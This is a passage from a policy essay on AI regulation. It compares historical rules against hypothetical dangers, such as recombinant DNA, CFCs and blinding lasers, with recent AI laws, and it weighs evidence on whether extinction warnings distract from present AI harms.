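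Testimony is also evidence, though about people rather than machines. Outsiders can't inspect an unreleased model, but they can learn that someone who works with such models fears them. People who had never heard that AI researchers feared extinction learned something important from the September post. Those who had followed the subject since 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, learned very little, so the same post could surprise the public and leave the anonymous Democrat on the House committee unmoved.

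### Too many causes for one September

At least four things could explain why the September warning spread when earlier ones had not. The break-ins may have prepared people to believe it. Opposition to data centres may have turned them against the industry. The insiders who confirmed Coxon's account may have made it credible, and the approaching election may have made politicians eager to comment. The table shows which of these conditions held at three points in 2026.

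| | Sharma resigns, February | Break-ins disclosed, July | Coxon resigns, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public knowledge of the break-ins | None | People were just learning of them | Nearly eight weeks old |
| Opinion on data centres | Turning against them | Majority opposed | Majority opposed |
| Support from current employees | None reported | Over 1,000 signed a letter about pacing | Several confirmed the fear of extinction |
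| Time until the midterms | About nine months | Under four months | Eight weeks |
| Response | About 1 million views in 48 hours | The letter and two bills | Over 100 million views and calls for action from dozens in Congress |

Lichtenberg favours opposition to data centres as the explanation. He cites three opinion trackers that show the public moving from an even split to majority opposition in February and March 2026, about when Sharma resigned. On July 18 protesters held 142 demonstrations against data centres in 42 states. By September the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, had both moved to pause or restrict construction. People already angry with AI companies would be readier to believe the worst of them. But most people complained about electricity bills, noise and water. The opposition was also just as strong in July, so on its own it can't explain why the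 break-ins caused less alarm than the resignation.

The confirmation by insiders has a similar problem. The July letter had far more signatories than Coxon had supporters, and they were more senior, including OpenAI's chief scientist and founders of Anthropic. The difference in September was that insiders spoke more bluntly. Hubinger's post was about everybody dying, while the letter was about pacing automated research, which takes some effort to understand.

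An approaching election explains politicians' haste better than it explains 100 million views. It also can't be enough on its own to produce a political response, because Leike resigned less than six months before the 2024 presidential election and no comparable response followed. The election may even have reduced what Congress did, because members were about to go home for it.

The idea that the July break-ins made people readier to act is probably the hardest to dismiss, and it would partly support the premise that demonstrating a danger creates political will. If it is right, the break-ins did create some of the missing will, but this stayed hidden until somebody gave people an occasion to express it. But any earlier event could have a delayed effect of this kind. There were also reports that summer of AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a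 much more capable model, at about the time of the resignation. Chance could have mattered too, since Lichtenberg points out that cascades often start for trivial reasons, such as which accounts share a post first.

Nearly all of these conditions grew stronger between February and September, so the largest response came when almost all of them were present. With three episodes and at least as many causes, we can't tell from the record how much each cause contributed. To find out, we would need a case in which one condition was missing. Britain is a partial example because it had no national election that autumn. Yet within about two days of Coxon's post, a former Treasury minister there had called for a treaty on superintelligence and a Labour MP had proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. This is evidence that the American election was not a necessary cause, although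 British politicians were reacting to an American story that the election may have helped to spread.

If pollsters had asked the same people about AI in June, August and late September, they could have seen whether worry rose after the break-ins or only after the resignation, and whether it rose most near planned data centres. Researchers could still have some people read an account of the July break-ins before Coxon's post and others read only the post, then compare how many in each group contact their representative.

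## Dangers regulated before any harm, and harms left unregulated

The European Union had a law on advanced AI before the July break-ins, whereas the United States still had no federal one months after them. Older dangers and AI's present harms help show how typical this is. Lawmakers have made a number of rules against hypothetical dangers and have left some well-documented harms without any, so seeing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for them to act.

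### Biologists who paused their own research

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, producing recombinant DNA. They often grew this DNA inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with genes from a virus that can cause tumours in animals. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, worried that bacteria carrying such genes could infect laboratory workers. Berg could not rule this out, so he paused that part of his research.

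In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues asked other scientists to join them in voluntarily halting two types of experiment (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*). One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other put DNA from animal viruses into a form that bacteria could copy. They wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the halt might end some worthwhile research. On the scale of demonstration, this danger was only argued. Experiments had shown that bacteria could take up foreign genes, but nobody had seen such bacteria make anyone ill.

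Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that they all observed the halt. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. Most of them agreed to resume the work under strict rules and, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, to match the precautions for each experiment to its estimated risk.

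The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American research of this kind, turned these ideas into guidelines in July 1976. Physical precautions ranged from ordinary good practice to airlocks, protective clothing and a shower before leaving. Some experiments also required a weakened strain of *E. coli*, of which only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory.

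The precautions burdened researchers, mostly by delaying their work. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who had warned at an earlier meeting that safety precautions would reduce the number of grants and delay the control of cancer. Within a few years, experience suggested that the danger was minimal, and the NIH relaxed its rules from 1979. In a 1977 television interview recounted in Distillations, Berg said the halt had been right for its time, but he did not know whether he would do the same again. He later thought that the early caution might have helped the technology succeed.

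If the danger was as small as it now seems, the halt was unnecessary, but it did fairly little harm because it lasted less than a year for most experiments. The guidelines also included a procedure for changing them, whereas a permanent law might have been harder to correct.

Recombinant DNA is a weaker precedent for AI legislation than people sometimes suggest. Congress considered several bills and passed none, and the NIH's main sanction was withholding funding. The scientists who had to stop their experiments had proposed the halt themselves. Hardly any industry existed to oppose it, since Genentech, one of the first companies to use the technique, was founded in 1976. AI companies, by contrast, had billions of dollars at stake before most legislators had thought about AI.

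### A treaty signed before the proof

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Other scientists had recently worked out that chlorine there would destroy ozone, the gas that absorbs most of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer, but nobody had yet measured any ozone loss.

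The United States acted on the theory anyway. In 1977 Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger health. In 1978 the government banned CFCs from most spray cans, where manufacturers had cheap alternatives to them. These measures came seven years or more before anyone reported a hole in the ozone layer, so they could not have been a response to it.

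British scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985, after finding that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which committed industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. According to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, the hole spurred governments on.

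Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, gave a different account in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*. He told the US Senate that most scientists then considered the ozone hole an anomaly, because their models had not predicted it and it might have had natural causes. Thirty years of measurements had found no significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes, where most people live, and the few readings of ultraviolet radiation at ground level showed a decrease.

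Benedick had some interest in making the treaty look far-sighted, but he cites scientific assessments from the time. The two accounts are also compatible, because the hole could have alarmed governments even if negotiators avoided using it as proof. Ozone is therefore an intermediate case. Experts had forecast the danger and the hole had appeared, but nobody had established what caused it or identified anyone it had harmed.

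The expected cost was high, and many governments resisted. The European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union all opposed controls on CFCs. Benedick's delegation found an official European instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. Documents in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) show intense disputes between US agencies in 1986 and 1987. Some officials suggested that people could wear hats and sunglasses. According to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*, the chemical company DuPont told Congress in 1987 that the science was not yet conclusive.

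American industry as a whole was less hostile. In September 1986, before the formal talks opened, a coalition of companies that made or used CFCs said it would accept international controls. Benedick attributes this to pragmatism and the growing scientific consensus. American producers had already lost the spray-can market at home, so they may also have preferred a treaty that bound their European rivals.

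In March 1988, six months after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, an international panel found that ozone over heavily populated parts of the northern hemisphere had fallen between 1969 and 1986, and that CFCs were responsible. Later that month DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments had signed the treaty without this proof, but the proof probably led them to make it much stricter. They later replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out and extended the treaty from 8 chemicals to more than 90.

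Waiting for proof would have been risky. Chlorine over Antarctica had roughly tripled, from 0.6 to 2 parts per billion, with no visible effect on ozone before the sudden collapse. CFCs also stay in the atmosphere for decades, so each year of delay would have added to damage that nobody could quickly reverse. The precaution also cost less than expected. Benedick argues that the treaty itself brought the cost down, because companies knew that substitutes would sell.

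### Lasers that no army had used in battle

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1973. When it tried again with Switzerland at a Red Cross conference in 1986, the vast majority of governments thought such weapons were science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), written by a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Between 1989 and 1991, the ICRC brought together laser engineers, eye doctors, psychologists and lawyers at four meetings to gather evidence. It published their findings, but most governments remained uninterested.

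In the spring of 1995, the Chinese company Norinco took a portable laser to an arms fair. The sales leaflet listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes among the laser's main uses. The US Army was meanwhile preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck writes that these developments ended much of the indifference to blinding lasers, because ministries had believed such weapons were a distant prospect, if they were possible at all.

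The danger had thus been shown in a test. American troops had taken two prototypes to the Gulf War without using them, and Inter Press Service mentions unsubstantiated reports that lasers had been used as weapons in the Iran–Iraq war. Evidence that the weapons were about to go on sale persuaded governments. The equivalent for AI would be a product with a dangerous ability, which can appear well before it harms anyone.

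The United States was the only country to oppose any new agreement at a preparatory meeting in January 1995. Human Rights Watch then published details of ten American laser programmes, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary. Human Rights Watch (1995) records that the government approved a contract for the rifle-mounted laser on August 31. The Pentagon reversed its policy the next day. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) quotes a senior official who said that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

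On October 13, 1995, a conference in Vienna adopted the ban on blinding laser weapons. Doswald-Beck says no weapon had been banned before its use on the battlefield since 1868, when governments outlawed small exploding bullets. The US Army cancelled its laser, a programme that Arkin puts at $250 million, about a thousandth of one year's American defence budget. The ban took effect in 1998 and has 109 parties, according to the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*.

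The agreement bans countries from using or transferring these weapons but not from making them, because several delegations thought a production ban would require inspections. It also covers only lasers specifically designed to blind, and exempts accidental blinding by other military lasers, including those aimed at optical equipment. Critics called this exemption a loophole, because a laser aimed at binoculars blinds the person looking through them without damaging the binoculars.

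The same conference had met mainly to tighten the rules on landmines, which had already killed and maimed many civilians. In the space of three weeks, the governments agreed to ban blinding lasers, which had no confirmed victims, but reached a deadlock on landmines. Armies around the world relied on landmines, whereas few had blinding lasers and the Pentagon had decided that it could do without them. In 1997 more than a hundred countries signed a separate treaty that banned anti-personnel mines completely, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out.

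### Europe's duties for the most capable models

The EU AI Act is a recent example of legislation on AI dangers that had not yet caused harm. The European Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, had no specific duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added them after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed millions of people what such a model could do. Like the Norinco laser, ChatGPT made the danger easier to believe without having hurt many people.

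The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on models with "systemic risk". Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces the definition, which includes "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Like the American ozone law of 1977, it requires only a reasonable expectation of harm. The European Commission's *Recital 110* gives examples, among them help with biological weapons, models that copy themselves, and "unintended issues of control". When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, people had argued that these dangers were real or forecast them, and had shown parts of some of them in tests. The recital also lists discrimination and disinformation, which were already happening, so the duties do not rest on hypothetical dangers alone.

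A model counts as posing systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047 and SB 53. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties mostly regulate process. However, since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to reduce a risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

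In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed the duties, proposing that developers of such models regulate themselves through codes of conduct, partly out of concern for European start-ups such as Mistral. The final law kept binding duties but let companies show compliance by following a voluntary code. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Elon Musk's company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

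It also helped that the duties would bind few companies. That may be changing. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. The Commission has few people to supervise them. According to Soares, the AI Office has 38 people on its safety team and 34 on its compliance team. It is too early to tell how firmly the Commission will enforce the duties when a company resists.

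### Sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes are close to an ideal case for the view that visible harm leads to law, and hardly anyone defends them in public. Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager, campaigned for federal legislation after a classmate made fake nude images of her. The House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025.

The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Platforms must also remove such images and copies of them within 48 hours of a request, according to the Federal Trade Commission in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026). The Commission began enforcing this duty in May 2026 and sent warning letters to a dozen websites. The law covers many platforms, but the large ones already had ways to report and remove images, and companies such as Meta supported the law. Civil liberties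 groups objected that people would abuse the short deadline to get lawful material removed.

Even here the law took a long time. Reddit users were sharing sexual deepfakes of actresses, the first well-known victims, in late 2017, more than seven years before the federal law. Harm to a few victims was not enough to bring about that law, which came only after the tools had become easier to use and the victims included schoolchildren as well as celebrities.

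The EU moved faster after a more concentrated scandal. Early in 2026, users of Musk's chatbot Grok generated thousands of nude images of real people, including minors, which caused an international outcry (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026). The EU added a ban to the AI Act that summer, and it has applied since December 2. It covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). That is more than twice the maximum for breaking the systemic-risk duties.

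Most AI companies can comply with the EU's nudification ban without giving up a product. They need adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Only businesses whose purpose is to undress people in photographs have to close. Enforcement is less certain. A week before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing it.

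Opposition can also appear after a law has passed. In July 2026 Musk's company xAI sued to block Minnesota's nudification ban. People who agree that a harm is real and shameful can still disagree about what a law against it should forbid. Mike Masnick, who runs the website Techdirt, has no sympathy for nudification apps but thinks the state drafted its law so broadly that it is unconstitutional.

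### Two bills on companion chatbots

Companion chatbots imitate a friend, partner or confidant. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversation with one. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the chatbot's maker and later supported SB 243, a California bill on companion chatbots. In August 2025, while the legislature was considering the bill, Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over his death.

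Newsom signed SB 243 on October 13, 2025. Chatbot operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and take steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. These requirements are modest, and some child-safety groups withdrew their support after late amendments narrowed the bill.

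California's legislators acted before science had settled the cause, which Bengio and colleagues still considered unclear a few months later. Grieving parents and records of conversations persuaded them to act without the kind of study that critics of SB 1047 had wanted for catastrophic risk. Legislators thus seem to require less proof of cause when there is a named victim, at least if the remedy is cheap.

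On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Technology companies lobbied hard against it, and Newsom objected that it might in effect ban minors from using these products. He knew about the same deaths when he made both decisions, and they were enough to persuade him to require reminders and procedures, but not to accept a rule that could have closed part of the market.

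### Hiring software and the postponed duties

The AI Act's most demanding rules for ordinary uses apply to systems it calls high-risk. These include software that companies and governments use to select job applicants, score borrowers or decide who receives public benefits. Providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and make human oversight possible.

The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model that treated foreign nationality as a sign of possible fraud, and it wrongly accused thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits. Many fell deeply into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Harsh laws and unyielding officials also caused much of the damage, but few AI harms have had larger political consequences.

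Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027. It has also postponed the duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. The European Commission justified its proposal for the delay by citing "implementation challenges" that companies and others had raised in consultations during 2025. In particular, the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes how the original proposal tied the delay to those standards.

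This argument is reasonable, because a small firm that sells recruitment software could spend heavily on compliance and then discover that the standard requires something else. But companies had also lobbied for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause. Applicants whom software treats unfairly had no comparable lobby, and many never learn why an employer rejected them. The postponement leaves them with less protection, though they can still rely on Europe's older laws on discrimination and data protection.

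The EU made this change in the same amendment that added the nudification ban. It kept the Commission's powers over general-purpose models on schedule, even though the companies had asked for a pause on those too. As a result, duties that cover loss of control became enforceable in August 2026, while duties prompted partly by actual discrimination did not. This order counts against the view that governments address AI's dangers only after they have caused harm.

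### Which factor fits best

The table grades each danger by what people knew when governments made their decision. The entries for cost and opposition are rough judgements.

| Rule | Degree of demonstration | Cost to those bound | Opposition | Actors to be bound | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA guidelines, 1976 | Argued | Moderate, mostly delay | Weak | Publicly funded laboratories | Adopted, later relaxed |
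| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Forecast, with an ozone hole of unproven cause | High in forecasts, lower in practice | Strong in Europe, weaker in American industry | Few producers, many users | Adopted, later tightened |
| Blinding laser ban, 1995 | Shown in tests | Low | Strong until the US reversal | Few armies with such lasers | Adopted with exceptions |
| Tighter landmine rules, 1995 | Serious harm | High | Strong | Many armies | Deadlock |
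| EU systemic-risk duties, 2024 | Argued to shown in tests, for the gravest dangers | Moderate | Moderate | Few companies | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2025 | Serious harm | Low | Weak | Many platforms | In force |
| SB 243, 2025 | Deaths, with the cause disputed | Low | Moderate | Companion chatbot operators | In force |
| AB 1064, 2025 | Deaths, with the cause disputed | High | Strong | Companion chatbot operators | Vetoed |
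| EU nudification ban, 2026 | Serious harm | Low for most companies | Weak | Many AI providers | In force |
| EU high-risk duties | Serious harm | High | Strong | Thousands of companies | Postponed |

How well a danger had been demonstrated explains the outcomes poorly. All three rules that failed or were delayed concerned harms with victims, while all four rules against less demonstrated dangers passed. The number of actors a rule would bind explains the outcomes somewhat better. It could help explain why the EU delayed the high-risk duties and kept the systemic-risk ones, but the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed even though it binds many platforms, and the two chatbot bills would have covered largely the same companies.

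Cost fits the cases best. The rules that failed or were delayed were all expensive for the people they would have bound, and most of the others had low or moderate costs. The Montreal Protocol is the exception, since governments expected it to be costly and signed it anyway. Opposition fits almost as well, partly because people fight rules that cost them money. But opposition is a less useful predictor, because it is easy to call it strong after it has won.

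Comparing decisions made by the same people at about the same time is more informative than the table as a whole. The Vienna conference banned blinding laser weapons but not landmines, Newsom signed one chatbot bill and vetoed another, and the EU banned nudification while postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems. The cheaper rule succeeded each time, but this is modest evidence, because it would happen one time in eight if each outcome were a coin toss.

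It is weaker still because people remember cases such as Asilomar and Montreal as examples of foresight but rarely remember warnings that no government acted on, especially if the danger never came. A list of such warnings might show that most hypothetical dangers get no rule, in which case demonstration would matter far more than the table suggests. Climate change, which experts forecast decades ago, would also count as a hypothetical danger that governments were slow to address, although the cost of addressing it would explain the delay equally well. To avoid this bias, a researcher could list the dangers that scientists warned about in, say, 1975, then grade the evidence and estimate the cost of a remedy for each before looking up what governments did.

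Demonstrating a danger can also weaken opposition to regulating it. DuPont changed its position within weeks of proof of ozone depletion, and governments stopped being indifferent to blinding lasers when they saw one for sale. A harmful AI incident might likewise make it harder for companies to resist a rule they had previously blocked.

The precedents give the most reason to expect testing rules, reporting rules and narrow bans. They give much less reason to expect a halt to training more capable models, because none of the rules adopted before proof of harm made a large industry stop developing its main product with nothing to sell in its place. CFC producers could sell substitutes, and the US Army had plenty of other weapons.

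## Whether preparing for superintelligence takes effort away from present harms

The distraction claim is that attention to future AI dangers reduces action on present harms. People have to draft, argue for and enforce testing and reporting rules for frontier models. If those people would otherwise have worked on sexual deepfakes or biased hiring software, the victims of present harms get less help because of a precaution against something that may never happen.

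### The claim in 2023 and in 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Gebru, Bender and two colleagues (2023), who had likened language models to "stochastic parrots" in a 2021 paper, replied within days in their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They wrote that the letter's hypothetical risks were the focus of a dangerous ideology that ignored actual harms. They named exploited workers, mass data theft, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power, and said the letter addressed none of these. That was slightly overstated, because the letter proposed watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic, and they agreed with that proposal.

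That June the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the editorial argued mainly that talk of doomsday feeds a race between nations that brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation, and that it lets a small group of technology executives dominate the discussion. The philosopher Huw Price criticises the editorial in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), quoting its comparison of extinction warnings to a magician's sleight of hand.

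Gebru and Bender still hold roughly the same view. In October 2026 Gebru's opinion was that claims of existential risk are overblown and that companies are engaged in "regulatory capture", shaping the rules that should control them, as reported in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). In November Bender warned that hype was steering regulators towards hypothetical risks while workers and public services already faced concrete harms, according to Focal News' *UW's Emily Bender* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who thinks many AI risks are real, made a similar complaint two days after Coxon's resignation, arguing in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that constant focus on the end of the world has made things worse.

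Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who doubts that anyone can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, said in 2025 that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had seen campaigners on present harms and campaigners on future ones benefit from each other's work, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate. *Nature* opened 2026 with an editorial called *This must be the year the world comes together on AI safety* (2026). The headline isn't a retraction, because a journal can want the world to come together on AI safety and still dislike talk of doomsday.

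### Three premises and a loaded word

The distraction claim needs three premises:

1. Some resource for dealing with AI is limited.
2. Work on future dangers draws on that same resource.
3. Present harms get less of it than they otherwise would.

The resource could be public attention, legislative time, money and staff, or space in a law. The premises may hold for one of these and fail for another. Attention to extinction could also replace attention to football or tax policy rather than to present harms, in which case the second premise would be false even though attention is limited.

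Calling the future danger a "distraction" also implies that it matters less than present harms. When a hospital moves a nurse from a patient with a sprained ankle to one having a heart attack, nobody calls the heart attack a distraction. If AI has a serious chance of killing everyone and governments can reduce it, moving some effort there is sensible even if present harms get less attention. Much of the disagreement over distraction is therefore about how large the risks are.

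Price proposes the slogan "big bang, low bar" for the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we should take it seriously. He suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. This is a good argument against ignoring extinction, but a minister with a fixed budget can't use it to decide how many inspectors to assign to that risk.

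### Five headlines about the end of the world

Elke Weber's 2006 paper on global warming drew on the idea of a "finite pool of worry", in which concern about one danger displaces concern about another. The evidence for this idea is mixed. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, and found little sign that the pandemic had reduced their concern about climate change.

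In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such narratives draw attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

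One group of participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. For "capability", they rated how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up two things, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third study measured capability, likelihood and impact. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings.

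| Rating | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
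| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment is needed because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual threshold of 0.05, three or four would look significant by luck.

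Only one of the seven changes in ratings of immediate harm is negative. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, on a scale that spans nine points. After adjustment, this result only just missed significance. A drop would be expected if the distraction claim were true, since a deepfake may seem minor compared with the end of humanity. But the third study was larger, asked each participant about every statement instead of one of each kind, and found a small change in the other direction. The article's title is still a bit stronger than its results, because failing to find distraction consistently doesn't prove that there is none.

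The control group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely. Reading about extinction did not reverse that order, and most polls that rank worries about AI find the same order.

These experiments measured opinions just after a brief exposure, so they could not detect what happens when newspapers cover extinction for months and have less space for anything else. The ratings also let people be very concerned about everything, like the polls that let voters name as many important issues as they like, whereas distraction is about which concerns people drop when they have to choose. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for rankings in their first two studies, but they base their argument on the ratings. Hoes words the conclusion carefully in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future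 Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Experiments on readers, however well designed, don't measure effects on budgets or legislation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human-like, similarly says that the results are evidence against individuals being distracted from present harms, but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms harder to see.

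### Searches and grants after the warnings of 2023

Swoboda and colleagues cite an analysis from late 2023 that examined Google searches, Twitter followers, grants and new policies before and after that spring's wave of extinction warnings. Its author worked in AI governance and disclosed being closer to the people worried about existential risk than to those focused on present harms.

Searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose after the warnings. Interest in AI was growing anyway, so the author used a model to try to separate the effect of extinction talk from the effect of general interest. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of their usual variation), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 standard deviations. Searches for copyright fell by the same amount, but copyright is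 a poor measure because people search for it for many reasons unrelated to AI. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero, and the author admitted that the model left out other likely causes.

The grants are more concrete evidence. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction warnings, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for Gebru's institute, DAIR, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. The MacArthur Foundation had given DAIR $1 million in 2021, and the analysis lists no new MacArthur grant to DAIR in 2023. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

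This is good evidence against an immediate collapse in funding, but not against a slower shift, because foundations often take months to decide on a grant and the analysis ended within a year of the warnings. The analysis also can't show what the same groups would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. The author's sympathies are a reason to check the choice of measures, but the grants themselves are documented.

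Work on future catastrophes and work on present harms do compete for money when a funder has already fixed the total. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that in June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced a programme of more than $130 million for biosecurity, cyber-resilience, safer models and AI's effects on young people. Any of that money spent on preventing engineered pandemics can't be spent on teenagers who talk to chatbots. But the programme might have been much smaller without worry about catastrophes, and young people could then have received less.

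Expertise is harder to expand than a budget because training someone to test a model properly takes years. In Scientific American in August 2023, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna complained that too much AI research came from company laboratories or from academic groups with disproportionate industry funding. If companies pay for most of the expertise, they influence which dangers experts study. That would be a problem for research on present harms even if the companies had no interest in superintelligence.

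### A committee has only one Tuesday

Legislative time is more strictly limited than people's capacity to worry. A committee that spends a morning on superintelligence can't spend that morning on hiring software. Some institutions recommend putting present harms first. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee said exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recommended in 2025 that policymakers spend most of their time on urgent risks while still learning to understand the existential threat.

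Swoboda and colleagues test whether talk of extinction has drawn attention away from present harms. They examine four effects that critics attribute to it: more hype and investment, executives dominating the policy debate, companies steering that debate towards the future, and politicians writing laws about the future. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it reduces attention to present harms. They conclude that the critics' claim is largely unsupported. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, but their evidence on legislation is public. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. In 2024, Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risks.

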